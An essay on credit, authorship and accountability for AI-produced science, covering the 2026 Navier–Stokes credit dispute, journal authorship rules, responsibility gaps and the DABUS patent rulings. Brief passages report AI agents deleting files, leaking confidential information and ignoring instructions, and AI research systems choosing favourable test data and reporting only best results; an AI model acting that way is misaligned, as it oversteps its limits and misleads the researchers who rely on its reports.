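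The comparison works less well for a general-purpose model. DeepMind built AlphaFold to predict protein structures, but most discoveries that customers make with Claude, such as finding reverse transcriptases, will have nothing to do with what Anthropic intended. If builders earned credit for all of them, a few companies would share the credit for a large part of science, as microscope makers have never done for biology.

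Bisht and colleagues point out that people still choose the problem, the data and the standard of success. This is a better argument for crediting the scientists who set up a search and those who supplied its data than for crediting the system's builders, who are often different people. Even for AlphaFold, biologists had defined the problem long before DeepMind took it up, and other scientists had measured the structures from which the system learned. The Nobel Prize also left out most of AlphaFold's builders. No more than three people can share a Nobel science prize, and the main AlphaFold paper of 2021 had more than thirty authors.

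### Who benefits when a model gets the credit?

Credit can't do all of its usual work for an AI agent. The agent has no career, and nothing suggests that a Nobel Prize would make it try harder. Developers do use reward signals in training, but these are scores that the developers choose, and a citation plays no part unless they decide that it should. Nor does an agent need credit to steer it towards neglected problems. People can simply tell some agents to try method A and others to try method B. (If AI systems turned out to have interests of their own, some of this would change.)

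Credit can still help trace a result to the AI model that produced it. Readers benefit from knowing which version of a model was used, especially if they later learn that this version tends to invent references. A record of successes and failures also helps scientists decide which system to trust. But a name such as "Claude" is too vague for either purpose because it covers several models, and the developer may withdraw any of them.

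The practical benefits of praising a model go mainly to its developer. A headline that credits Claude with a discovery may bring Anthropic customers and investors, while Claude receives nothing. It may also make it harder for the scientists who chose the question to get their next grant. A journal that credits "the model" is therefore still giving credit to an interested party.

*Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, a physics paper from February 2026, shows how awkward assigning scientific credit can become. It concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had usually assumed that one kind of gluon interaction had zero amplitude, meaning that it could not happen. Alfredo Guevara, Alexandru Lupsasca, David Skinner and Andrew Strominger found that the amplitude was not zero under special conditions and worked out the simplest cases by hand. GPT-5.2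 Pro then suggested a general formula, an internal OpenAI model proved it, and the physicists checked it.

The fifth author was Kevin Weil, the OpenAI manager who had made the mistaken claim about the Erdős problems. He was reportedly listed on behalf of GPT-5.2. If so, the arrangement satisfies the rule that authors must be people, but it makes the record less accurate, because databases will credit Weil for the model's contribution. Readers would have learned more from a plain statement of what each model did, with no stand-in author.

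### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The largest quarrel over credit so far began in September 2026 and involves the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, offered $1 million to anyone who could settle whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out flowing smoothly always stays smooth. The alternative is a "blow-up", where the equations give part of the fluid an infinite speed within a finite time. Clay accepts any of four answers. In A and B the flow stays smooth, while in C and D it can break down and a smooth outside force may push the fluid.

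Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, had worked on related equations for about a year. They used models from several companies, including OpenAI's coding tool Codex, which Buckmaster paid for from his research funds. On 15 August they obtained their main result, a blow-up for the Euler equations (the Navier–Stokes equations without friction) with an outside force. A week later they had checked it in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. Hindustan Times' *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem* reports that Buckmaster credited the underlying idea to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent years studying how a carefully shaped force could make a fluid break down.

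OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that two of the Clay prize problems had been solved. They had been training a powerful new model since 28 August, and they set it to work on all the open prize problems. They gave different groups of agents different versions of each problem, suggesting answers A and B to some groups and C and D to others. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents produced a blow-up for the Euler equations with no external force.

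The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. They also used Codex to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on. On 5 September, 88 hours after the first launch, a group of about 10,000 agents reached a proof of answers C and D. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, needed 17 more hours to write and verify the proof in Lean.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison estimated that the output for all the problems would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. The Navier–Stokes share would cost about $6.5 million at the same prices. Willison (2026) adds in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run.

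The agents found the proof, helped by several choices that people made. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls the agents autonomous but says that OpenAI's mathematicians directed them. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that the paper's author is OpenAI. The paper names neither the model nor those mathematicians as an author. The society adds that the strategy closely follows one that Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested in work the paper cites.

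#### The calls of 6 September

Buckmaster published a statement with the Euler results hours before OpenAI's announcement. According to Hindustan Times, he says he wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI on 3 September to correct the rumour, and that the reply offered him computing power and asked for details so they could avoid competing. Two calls followed on 6 September. He says OpenAI first told him that its model had only been given the problem statement, but that other staff corrected this during the call, and he learned that a whole team had made several attempts with a vast amount of computing.

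Buckmaster says OpenAI then offered him two arrangements. In one, he and Alpöge would release their Euler work first, and OpenAI would follow with Navier–Stokes a day later. In the other, Buckmaster alone would write the Navier–Stokes paper and acknowledge that an OpenAI model had found the proof. He refused both. He says Sébastien Bubeck, who led the work at OpenAI, twice asked for Alpöge's removal as an author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. He also says that when he threatened to go public, someone asked him why he would ruin his career, a question Axios attributes to Bubeck.

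OpenAI describes the same contact as an offer to release the results together and recognise the pair's priority in a joint announcement. It says it believed they had also solved Navier–Stokes, and learned only during these discussions that their result was for Euler. It also says it offered to show them its prompts and, later, the proof. Its account does not mention authorship or Buckmaster's earlier email. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", and Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinin matematik başarısına hırsızlık gölgesi düştü* reports that he denied asking for Alpöge's name to be removed.

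The two sides agree that OpenAI proposed coordinated publication but disagree about Alpöge. If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI tried to make authorship depend on a person's employer. That would break another of Merton's norms, universalism, under which scientists judge a contribution without regard to who made it. The second arrangement would also have put Buckmaster's name on a paper about a proof he had not produced. Even if the paper had acknowledged the model, only readers who looked for the acknowledgement would have learned that the proof was not his.

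#### The drafts in Codex

Buckmaster and Alpöge had kept their drafts in Codex, and their main result was already there when OpenAI began training its new model. Buckmaster therefore asked whether the model had learned from their drafts. He argued that hardly anyone was pursuing blow-ups with an outside force, and that no system given only the problem statement would arrive at this approach within days.

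OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before the pair released it, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. In November, Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported a stronger denial from OpenAI, which said that an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from what Buckmaster typed into Codex, even through training. Because the company investigated itself, an outside check of the training data would still be useful.

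The similarity between the two approaches is weaker evidence of a leak from Codex than it first appears. Answers C and D openly allow a force, and OpenAI had suggested them to some of the agents. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their work. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, but that its Euler proof, according to Bubeck, used a completely different one. Public papers could explain this pattern without a leak. The dates still allow for a leak, and Buckmaster could not be expected to prove one without access to OpenAI's records.

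De-identification would not have solved his problem. It removes information about who wrote something, but The Indian Express' *Navier-Stokes problem* notes that the ideas themselves may remain. Removing a person's name may protect their privacy, but others would need that name to credit them. Another mathematician, Andreas Thom, has asked whether his private ChatGPT conversations contributed to an earlier OpenAI result. An OpenAI researcher told him that this "did not happen", but Thom said the answer left open whether the company had used the conversations in training.

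#### What the rumour contributed

Even if no draft reached the model, Buckmaster and Alpöge's work affected OpenAI's. The company says the rumour helped inspire its effort, and that it later realised the rumour was about them. Without their progress, OpenAI might have tried the same problem some months later or started with a different one. Buckmaster and Alpöge therefore have a good claim to have caused the timing of the proof, though not its content, but no convention grants authorship for being the subject of a rumour. Willison compares the situation to computer security, where hearing that a flaw exists can be enough for someone to set agents to find it.

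This matters for Merton's bargain, in which scientists share findings and receive recognition. The newsletter Understanding AI argues that mathematicians consider it bad form to hear of a colleague's promising results and then race to finish first, because everyone would otherwise have to work in secret. A defender of OpenAI could reply that no mathematician owns a problem, and that the world gained a proof sooner. Both points are fair, but secrecy also does harm, and some of that harm has already appeared. Buckmaster apologised for the poor quality of the September papers, saying outside pressure had forced him to release them early. NDTV's *OpenAI's 377 Math Findings 'Destroyed Careers Of Young Mathematicians'* reports that by October he was keeping ideas he considered original out of AI tools. He also said that OpenAI's release that month of hundreds more results had wiped out whole research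 programmes of early-career mathematicians.

#### The prize and the November claims

OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the Millennium Prize. It still took a good deal of credit, since it is the named author of the proof and presented the result as evidence of how fast its models are improving. To a company that had spent millions of dollars on the attempt, the publicity was probably worth more than the prize money.

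Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". The Irish Times' *Who was George Gabriel Stokes?* (2026) reports that specialists were still working through the 166-page proof in October and finding it hard to read. Hassabis, who shared the AlphaFold prize and leads a competitor of OpenAI, said that his company preferred to work with mathematicians to understand how an answer came about. The Lean check gives strong grounds for believing the theorem but does not help anyone follow the ideas or see whose they were.

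On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming a Navier–Stokes blow-up with no outside force, the version OpenAI had left open. According to Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI*, they released it before they had finished editing because they feared others would get there first. When Hindustan Times reported on the paper, the team had not yet released a file of numerical data needed to check a key step, so nobody else could fully verify the claim.

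The same day, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of Clay's problems, about the distribution of prime numbers. "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof," he wrote. OpenAI had described its own proof as the product of an internal system, whereas Alpöge presented himself as the discoverer and Claude as his companion. He also said that Claude had moved faster than he could in the final stages and had suggested ideas that surprised him. Two organisations that specialise in Lean certified the Riemann proof on 21 November, but no person had read all 17 million lines of it.

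Clay considers a solution only after it has been in print for at least two years and mathematicians have generally accepted it. Clay therefore cannot award either prize before late 2028, and until then it does not have to decide how much of a proof a person must have produced, or even understood, to receive one.

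## Who answers for the result

A mathematician who cannot follow a step in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof needs someone to ask, regardless of who receives the prize. Accountability in science includes answering such questions, withdrawing unreliable results, and accepting sanctions for carelessness or fraud.

In the antibiotic case, suppose a chemist abroad repeats the published toxicity test and gets a much worse figure. The authors have to send her their data and explain how they got their figure. If they find a small error that doesn't change the conclusion, the journal prints a correction. If the figure was badly wrong, the authors or the editor retract the paper, which stays online with a notice that it is no longer reliable. If someone invented the figure, the university investigates, and that person may lose a job or a grant.

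An AI agent could do some of this work, such as searching its own logs for the mistake and drafting the correction. But somebody else would have to decide whether to send it, and the agent has no job or grant to lose.

### What journals ask of authors

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, sets four conditions for authorship. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must:

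1. contribute substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data;
2. draft the work or review it critically for important intellectual content;
3. approve the final version;
4. agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by ensuring that questions about the accuracy or integrity of any part receive a proper investigation and an answer.

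A person must meet all four criteria to count as an author. Authors should also know which colleague is responsible for which part, and have confidence in the integrity of one another's work.

An agent that analysed the data and wrote the draft would arguably meet the first two conditions. It could not meet the other two, because they require a decision and a promise. ICMJE excludes chatbots from authorship on the ground that they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality, and it holds humans responsible for any submitted material that AI helped produce.

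ICMJE (2026) added a separate section on AI to its recommendations in January. Authors may not cite an AI system as an author, and ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* makes them responsible for crediting sources the system drew on without attribution. Failing to disclose AI use may count as misconduct in some circumstances, according to ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*.

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, takes the same position. COPE (2023) holds that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the submitted work. They also have no legal standing, so they cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements. Authors are fully responsible for their manuscript, including the parts an AI tool produced. Wong (2026), in *An update on AI in Academic Publishing*, notes that more nuanced guidance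 has appeared since, some of it from COPE.

COPE also revised its advice on retraction in 2025. Journals should now retract a paper if they cannot verify its authorship or have serious concerns about accountability for the research, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. Undisclosed AI involvement is another ground for retraction. An editor could therefore have reason to retract a paper whose findings are correct because nobody can answer for them. According to Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics updates retraction guidelines*, a correction is enough only for a small error that leaves the conclusions intact and involves no misconduct.

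Most of the editors who took part in *Algorithmic scholarship and academic evaluation* agreed that human authors must remain accountable, but they struggled to say where assistance becomes delegation. One said that using AI to correct grammar felt very different from using it to draft an argument. Having an agent run a project for days goes well beyond both uses.

### The argument from moral agency

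The journals' rules give little explanation of why an AI system cannot take responsibility. Resnik and colleagues offer an explanation that can be summarized in four steps.

1. An author must be able to take moral responsibility for the work.
2. To be morally responsible for something, a party must have caused it, be a moral agent, and have had a duty concerning it.
3. AI research agents can cause results, but they are not moral agents and so have no duties.
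4. AI research agents therefore cannot be authors.

Their example is a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child caused the damage but isn't morally responsible for it, because a three-year-old cannot make decisions based on moral principles. The parent may well be responsible, because she is a moral agent who had a duty to supervise the child and helped cause the damage by failing to do so. A researcher who lets an AI agent run unsupervised is in much the same position as the parent, except that the researcher has a harder time seeing the damage coming.

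Blame requires causation, but some kinds of accountability do not. A professor who takes over a laboratory may have to answer questions about her predecessor's data, and an editor has to deal with a faulty paper that he had no part in writing. Their positions give them a duty to explain or correct faults they did not cause.

The claim that AI agents are not moral agents is the most disputed step. Resnik and colleagues think that a moral agent acts because it understands its duty and is internally motivated to do it. An AI system may follow an instruction never to invent data, but on this view it neither understands why inventing data is wrong nor cares. They find too little evidence that current systems have what such understanding requires, which they say includes a body, consciousness, self-awareness, a personal history and emotions such as guilt. They admit that these claims are controversial.

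In 2004 Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued that an artificial system can be a moral agent without having mental states, provided that it interacts with its surroundings, acts with some independence and adapts. But they separated moral agency from responsibility. On their account, people may modify or delete a system that does harm but have no reason to blame it. Their account therefore does not support the claim that an AI system can take responsibility for a paper.

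Resnik and colleagues don't rule out that AI systems may later become moral agents, but they point out that an eight-year-old who will be an adult in ten years cannot vote now. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to credit today's systems for what their successors may be able to do.

The argument could also be made without any claim about consciousness. In *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, Mo (2026) argues that scientists accept explanations from people, whose reasoning is also hidden, because people have reputations to protect, colleagues can question them, and institutions can punish them for misconduct. An AI agent can answer questions too, but its answers may not match how it reached the result, and it faces no consequences if they are wrong. This is enough to show that today's agents cannot do what journals need from an author, whether or not they understand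 their work.

The other way to defend the rule is to say what authorship is for. In their 2023 statement, a group of bioethics editors concede that excluding AI systems for lack of moral responsibility can look like "sheer stipulation", since the systems might one day write as well as people. Kaebnick, Magnus and colleagues (2023), in *Editors' statement on the responsible use of generative AI technologies*, reply that their journals exist partly to maintain a community of people who think responsibly together, and that producing publishable papers is not enough. This is a reasonable aim for a bioethics journal. It has less force for a database of protein structures, where readers mostly want the structures to be right. (Resnik and Hosseini also signed the statement, so it is not independent support for their later paper.)

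### Can human authors answer for a whole paper?

The first step of the argument assumes human authors can take responsibility for their papers. Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, objects that in much of science they can't. A statistician may analyse the data from a drug trial while understanding little of the hypothesis behind it. A doctor who runs the trial at one hospital may be unable to comment usefully on the rest. In what philosophers call radically collaborative research, nobody understands both the paper's overall contribution and how each part supports it. Some models have grown over so many years that no one can now reconstruct why they work as they do.

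Levy sees two ways to read the ICMJE's accountability condition. If it requires an author to vouch for the accuracy of every part of the work, many current authors fail it, including some who publish in the committee's member journals. If it only requires an author to ensure that someone investigates any problem, Levy thinks it is too weak, because a research coordinator who took no part in the study could do that.

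The weaker reading is closer to the wording and more defensible than Levy allows. An author must meet all four conditions, so the coordinator still would not qualify without a substantial contribution. The statistician can honestly promise that if someone challenges the clinical data, she will make sure a competent person looks into it. An AI agent cannot make this promise, or at least nobody could hold it to that promise.

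Levy offers three ways to bring the rules into line with practice:

- Journals could drop accountability and give authorship to anyone who makes a substantial intellectual contribution. Some AI systems would then already qualify.
- They could enforce the strict reading, which would exclude AI systems and a great many people. Those people might get a lesser status that Levy calls "authorship-lite", and some large projects would have no authors at all.
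- They could hold each author accountable for his or her own contribution only. This would change least, and AI systems would still not qualify.

Levy agrees with Resnik and colleagues that an AI system can't take responsibility for a paper, but they disagree about whether an author has to. Resnik and colleagues reply that when data are irreproducible or images look fabricated, someone must answer for them, especially if a regulator has approved a medicine based on them. They compare an AI agent to a car's fuel pump, which may be "responsible" for a breakdown, though a mechanic repairs it rather than blaming it. Their reply shows that every paper needs someone accountable, but not that every author must be accountable for everything.

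Levy's objection defeats the claim that an author must be responsible for the whole paper, but not the narrower claim that an author must answer for at least his or her own part. Today's agents cannot answer for anything, so the narrower claim is enough to keep them off the list of authors. A journal could avoid this conclusion only by dropping the accountability requirement altogether, and it would then need some other way to make sure that somebody deals with errors.

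*Creating a responsible authorship culture in science* proposes a workable division in which all authors answer for their own contributions and at least some take responsibility for having problems in any part of the work investigated and resolved. This covers everything when all the contributors are human. But if an AI agent did the statistics, nobody answers for them as a statistician would unless a human author agrees to.

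### When nobody qualifies as an author

Resnik and colleagues begin their paper with a scientist who gives an AI agent a research project and hears back two weeks later. The agent has planned the work, directed other agents and laboratory robots, hired a few people for jobs the robots couldn't do, and written a draft. The scientist is pleased with the draft, revises it and approves it for submission.

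This scientist may not qualify as an author under the ICMJE rules. Revising and approving the draft meets the second and third conditions, and she can promise to be accountable. But the agent designed the study and analysed the data, and ICMJE does not accept general supervision of a research group as a sufficient contribution. The agent can't be an author either, so the paper would then have none. Some writers conclude that journals should name the agent as the author and thank the scientist in the acknowledgements.

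Resnik and colleagues answer that people should contribute more from the start to prevent the situation. If it does arise, a person could still audit the data, reproduce an experiment or propose another interpretation, though they consider this second best. An audit by someone who understands the field would make the paper more reliable and give it an author. But this rule could encourage token contributions from people who want their names on a paper. It also doesn't cover a correct and useful result that an agent has already produced and that nobody has time to audit.

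Another option is to separate the person who vouches for a paper from the people who produced it. In 1997 Drummond Rennie, Veronica Yank and Linda Emanuel proposed replacing authors with contributors, whose work the paper would describe, and guarantors, who would answer for the whole paper. A scientist could be the guarantor of an agent's study without claiming to have designed it, but she would have to do more than skim the draft, because she would need to understand the study well enough to defend it.

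OpenAI avoided the difficulty by naming only itself as the author of the Navier–Stokes proof. A medical journal would probably have asked for individual names too, because the ICMJE allows a group to publish under a collective name but asks which members take credit and responsibility.

### What users owe

If an agent cannot answer for its work, the people who use it have more duties. Resnik and colleagues say these people must oversee the agent carefully, disclose what it did, and be accountable for the research after publication.

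Overseeing an agent means staying involved throughout and treating it like a graduate student who will make mistakes and need criticism. This takes time and gives up some of the agent's efficiency. Resnik and colleagues accept this loss because agents have deleted files, shared confidential information and ignored instructions. They allow that some routine work, such as screening molecules, may need less supervision in future.

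Disclosure should cover the agent's exact contribution and the name and version of the system. Resnik and colleagues also suggest giving each agent an identifying number, like the serial number of a microscope, so that others can trace errors to it. Editors face a similar problem when a human author commits fraud. They cannot assume that the author's earlier papers are valid, and ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct* advises them to ask the author's institution about those papers or consider retracting them. If a model invents data in one study, other papers that used it become suspect too. These may come from hundreds of unconnected laboratories, and nobody could find them without a record of which version each paper used.

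Accountability after publication includes answering questions from scientists and the public, sharing data and code, correcting the record and responding to accusations of misconduct. If an AI agent fabricated data or copied text, Resnik and colleagues would hold the human scientist morally responsible. They see why this might seem harsh, since a professor is not usually fully responsible for a student's fraud. But unlike a student, an agent can't take the blame, and they think it would be indefensible to say that no one is responsible.

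### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that there may sometimes be no one who can justly be held responsible for what a machine does. We normally hold its maker or operator responsible because they can predict and control its behavior. A machine that learns from experience, however, may behave in ways that neither could have predicted. Matthias concluded that it would then be unjust to blame either of them, and the machine itself cannot be blamed. He called this a responsibility gap. He thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that its usual ways of assigning responsibility no longer covered every case.

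Suppose the antibiotic team did everything a careful laboratory would do. They checked the agent's analysis, repeated its main calculations and ran the standard toxicity tests. But the agent had dropped some early data because of an obscure error in its code, and a technician elsewhere fell ill as a result. Nobody involved could reasonably have known about the error.

One reply is that people can be responsible for a mistake without having predicted that particular mistake. A person who keeps a dangerous dog can't say whom it will bite, but knows that it may bite someone. Researchers likewise know that agents make errors, and by choosing to use an agent they accept a foreseeable kind of risk. On this view, someone is responsible in many cases where nobody seems to be. The reply works less well when the users took every sensible precaution, because people who run a reasonable risk with proper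 care are not usually at fault when it goes wrong.

Others think people can close the gap by volunteering. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that someone senior could agree in advance to take responsibility for what an autonomous weapon does. Authors do something similar when they sign the ICMJE agreement. Their signature can oblige them to explain, correct and perhaps pay compensation, but it can't make a careful author guilty of carelessness.

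Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are four responsibility gaps. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain to those affected what happened, no public body that can give citizens an account of its decisions, or nobody who feels obliged to prevent harm. These gaps need different remedies. Better records, for example, make it easier to explain what happened, but they do not make anyone blameworthy.

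John Danaher has argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome, because leaving part of the burden to a machine may help people who must make tragic choices. An exhausted doctor deciding which patient gets a bed may find this appealing, but it has little appeal in science, where readers of a faulty paper need somebody to fix it.

Resnik and colleagues infer that humans must take responsibility because it would be unacceptable if nobody did. This does not work as an argument about blame, since a bad outcome can be nobody's fault, but it works much better as an argument about duties. Every published result needs someone to explain and correct it, so journals and universities can require that there be such a person before the work begins. The antibiotic authors would then have to answer the technician's questions and retract the paper, even if an investigation cleared them of fault.

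American rules on research misconduct already allow for this difference. An institution can find that a scientist committed misconduct if he acted recklessly, even if he didn't intend to deceive. Resnik and colleagues think that using AI in research without reviewing its output would qualify as reckless, but they want clearer guidance on how to distinguish recklessness from negligence. It is fairly easy to call a scientist reckless if he never opened the agent's data file, and much harder if he examined a sample of it and missed the error.

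### The moral crumple zone

Institutions that insist on having a responsible human may also choose the wrong one. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. The term compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

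One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots lost control of a plane they could have kept flying. Many accounts blamed the pilots. Elish drew attention to the automation, which had left them with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude and then returned control to them in an emergency. The pilots did make mistakes, but a report that covers only those mistakes does nothing to change the conditions that could lead to another accident.

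A laboratory could easily create a position like this. Mo proposes that papers state which human is responsible for verifying each AI contribution, so that readers know whom to ask. That person may be a doctoral student. Spending only ten minutes on the log of each of the 949 sessions in Anthropic's enzyme search would take her 158 hours, or about four working weeks. If she has two days, readers can learn very little from her signature about whether the work is sound, though the university will still know whom to blame.

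People who answer for a result need access to records as well as time. Mo describes an evaluation in which Luo and colleagues found faults in two AI systems that do machine-learning research, such as choosing favourable test data and reporting only the best results. These faults were easy to miss in the finished paper, and detecting them required the logs and code from the whole process. A student who receives only the draft can't fairly be expected to answer for such faults. Mo suggests it would be more realistic for software to make routine checks and for people to examine random samples and anything unusual, fully reviewing only the claims with the most at stake.

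Responsibility also depends on authority. In *Owning what one did not make*, Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a manager who approves an email that a secretary wrote. The manager is responsible for sending it. They argue that the person who owes others an explanation is the one who knows about the relevant decisions and has the power to approve or release the work. By this standard, the head of the laboratory, who can hold back the paper, should answer for more than the student who cannot.

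The opposite mistake is to blame the machine. The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury calls this "moral outsourcing", and it helps people avoid discussing a decision to use a cheap or untested system. Investigators should therefore ask what each person knew, had time to check and could have stopped. They may find that the student did her job and that whoever set the deadline was at fault.

### How people assign credit and blame

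Philosophers disagree about who deserves blame, but reputations depend on whom people actually blame. In 2023 a group of ethicists predicted that using generative AI would make credit harder to earn and leave blame unchanged. A person who puts in little effort has achieved less, but someone who carelessly publishes harmful material is at fault however they produced it.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested part of this idea on 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore. Participants read about Robin, who publishes a blog post after skimming it. Robin writes the post by hand, with a standard language model, or with a personalised model further trained on Robin's earlier writing. The post contains either helpful information or harmful disinformation. Each participant read one version and rated from 0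 to 100 how much credit or blame Robin deserved.

The table gives the main differences in points. The figures in brackets are Cohen's d, the difference divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Country | Credit: standard model compared with no AI | Credit: personalised model compared with standard | Blame: standard model compared with no AI |
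|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5 (0.74) | +14.3 (0.58) | +11.4 (0.67) |
| United States | −24.7 (0.96) | +17.6 (0.68) | +5.5 (0.33), not significant |
| China | −11.8 (0.59) | +5.1 (0.26), not significant | −3.1 (0.20), not significant |
| Singapore | No usable data | +17.6 (0.68) | No usable data |

In all three countries with usable data, participants gave Robin less credit for using a standard model than for writing by hand. With a personalised model, Robin got about as much credit as for writing by hand. Some participants explained that the model was drawing on Robin's own earlier work. The type of model significantly affected blame only in China, where participants blamed Robin 5.3 points more for using the personalised one. That difference was no longer significant after adjusting for participants' experience of AI and attitudes to technology.

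The results for credit are fairly convincing because they are large and similar in several countries. The evidence that AI leaves blame unchanged is weaker. British participants blamed Robin considerably more for using AI, which nobody had predicted. The difference among American participants was in the same direction, and with about 77 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Earp and colleagues excluded about 30% of British participants and 28% of Americans, mostly for failing a comprehension check. In Singapore, a programming error spoiled the comparison with the no-AI condition.

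Robin is careless in every version of the story, so the study can't show how people would judge a user who checked the output thoroughly and still missed an error. Participants also had no chance to blame the model, its developer or Robin's employer. The study compared using AI with writing by hand, so Robin may have lost credit simply for having help. A version in which a human assistant writes the post would separate the effect of using AI from the effect of having help. In October 2026, Hong and colleagues still listed as a hypothesis the claim that delegating to AI reduces credit more than blame in matched comparisons with human help.

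The way an AI system is described can also change how people assign responsibility. In 2020 Ziv Epstein, Sydney Levine, David Rand and Iyad Rahwan studied reactions to AI-generated art, after Christie's sold a portrait made with AI for $432,500. People who saw the system as more humanlike assigned it more responsibility for the picture. The researchers also described the system as a tool to some participants and as an agent to others, and those who read about an agent gave more responsibility to the system and less to the artist. Headlines saying that "Claude" discovered an enzyme might have a similar effect on how readers see the scientists, but we can't infer from an experiment about pictures how large it would be, or whether research colleagues would be as easily swayed as the public.

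The closest evidence on moral crumple zones comes from Edmond Awad and colleagues, who asked people about fatal accidents in which a human and an automated system shared control of a car. When only one of them had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine, so they did not simply blame the nearest human. When both had made errors, participants blamed the machine less.

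Scientists and the agents they use will often both have made errors, since almost anyone who misses a mistake could have checked a little more. An experiment could give research-integrity officers the same faulty paper and vary how many hours the researcher had to check it, whether she could see the agent's logs, and whether she could delay publication. If the officers' verdicts hardly changed, that would be good evidence that universities were blaming people for things they could not control.

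## Inventorship and ownership in law

Patent law has long treated inventing something and controlling it as separate matters, since many inventors work for an employer. A chemist is named on the patent as the inventor, while her employer owns the patent and decides who may use the invention. But the employer usually gets its rights from her, and it is unclear what happens if an AI agent did the work that would have made her the inventor.

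### Inventor, author, owner and licensee

The table shows the main legal positions and who might hold them in the antibiotic case.

| Position | Meaning | In the antibiotic case |
|---|---|---|
| Inventor | The person who came up with a new product or process | One or more of the researchers, if anyone |
| Author | The person who created a text, picture or other work that copyright protects | Whoever wrote the paper about the compound |
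| Owner | The person or organisation that holds the patent or copyright | The university, as employer |
| Licensee | Someone whom the owner allows to use the invention or work, often for a fee | A drug manufacturer |

Copyright law and journals define authorship differently. A statistician who wrote none of a paper's text may be an author under the journal's rules but not under copyright law. Copyright also covers only how a paper expresses its findings. The university could use it to stop someone from reprinting the paper, but would need a patent to stop them from making the compound.

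Under Britain's Patents Act 1977, the right to a patent belongs first to the inventor. An employer can take priority if the invention came out of an employee's normal duties, as can someone who made an agreement with the inventor beforehand. Any of them can pass the right on to a successor. The Act allows a patent to be granted to these parties "and to no other person", so anyone other than the inventor must claim through the inventor. An inventor whose employer owns the patent still has the right to be named on it, so she keeps the credit even without control of the patent.

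### The DABUS cases

The American computer scientist Stephen Thaler set out to test how patent law treats an invention with no human inventor. From 2018 he applied in several countries for patents on a light for attracting attention in an emergency and a food container with a fractal-shaped wall. He said that an AI system called DABUS had devised both by itself. He named DABUS as the inventor and claimed the patents on the ground that he owned DABUS. Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, argued for him in the American and British courts.

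The American and British courts accepted Thaler's account of what DABUS had done, and nobody investigated it, so their decisions are not evidence of what the system could do.

In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the US Federal Circuit ruled that Stephen Thaler could not name his AI system, DABUS, as an inventor on a patent application. The court relied on the wording of the Patent Act, which defines an inventor as an "individual". The Supreme Court had already said that this word ordinarily means a human being. The Act also refers to the inventor as "himself or herself", never "itself", and requires a sworn statement of what the inventor believes. Thaler had submitted that statement on DABUS's behalf, along with a document assigning its rights to himself. The judges did not decide whether an AI system can have beliefs, but found nothing in the record showing that one can. They noted that earlier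 cases had held that companies and states cannot be inventors either. They left open whether people can patent inventions they make with AI assistance.

The UK Supreme Court unanimously reached the same result in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023). The Patents Act 1977 defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention, and the court held that this must be a human being. Thaler also claimed the patents as the machine's owner, relying on accession, the property rule under which a farmer who owns a cow also owns its calf. Lord Kitchin, who wrote the judgment, rejected this argument because the rule concerns physical things that come from other physical things, and he found no principled basis for extending it to concepts for new devices.

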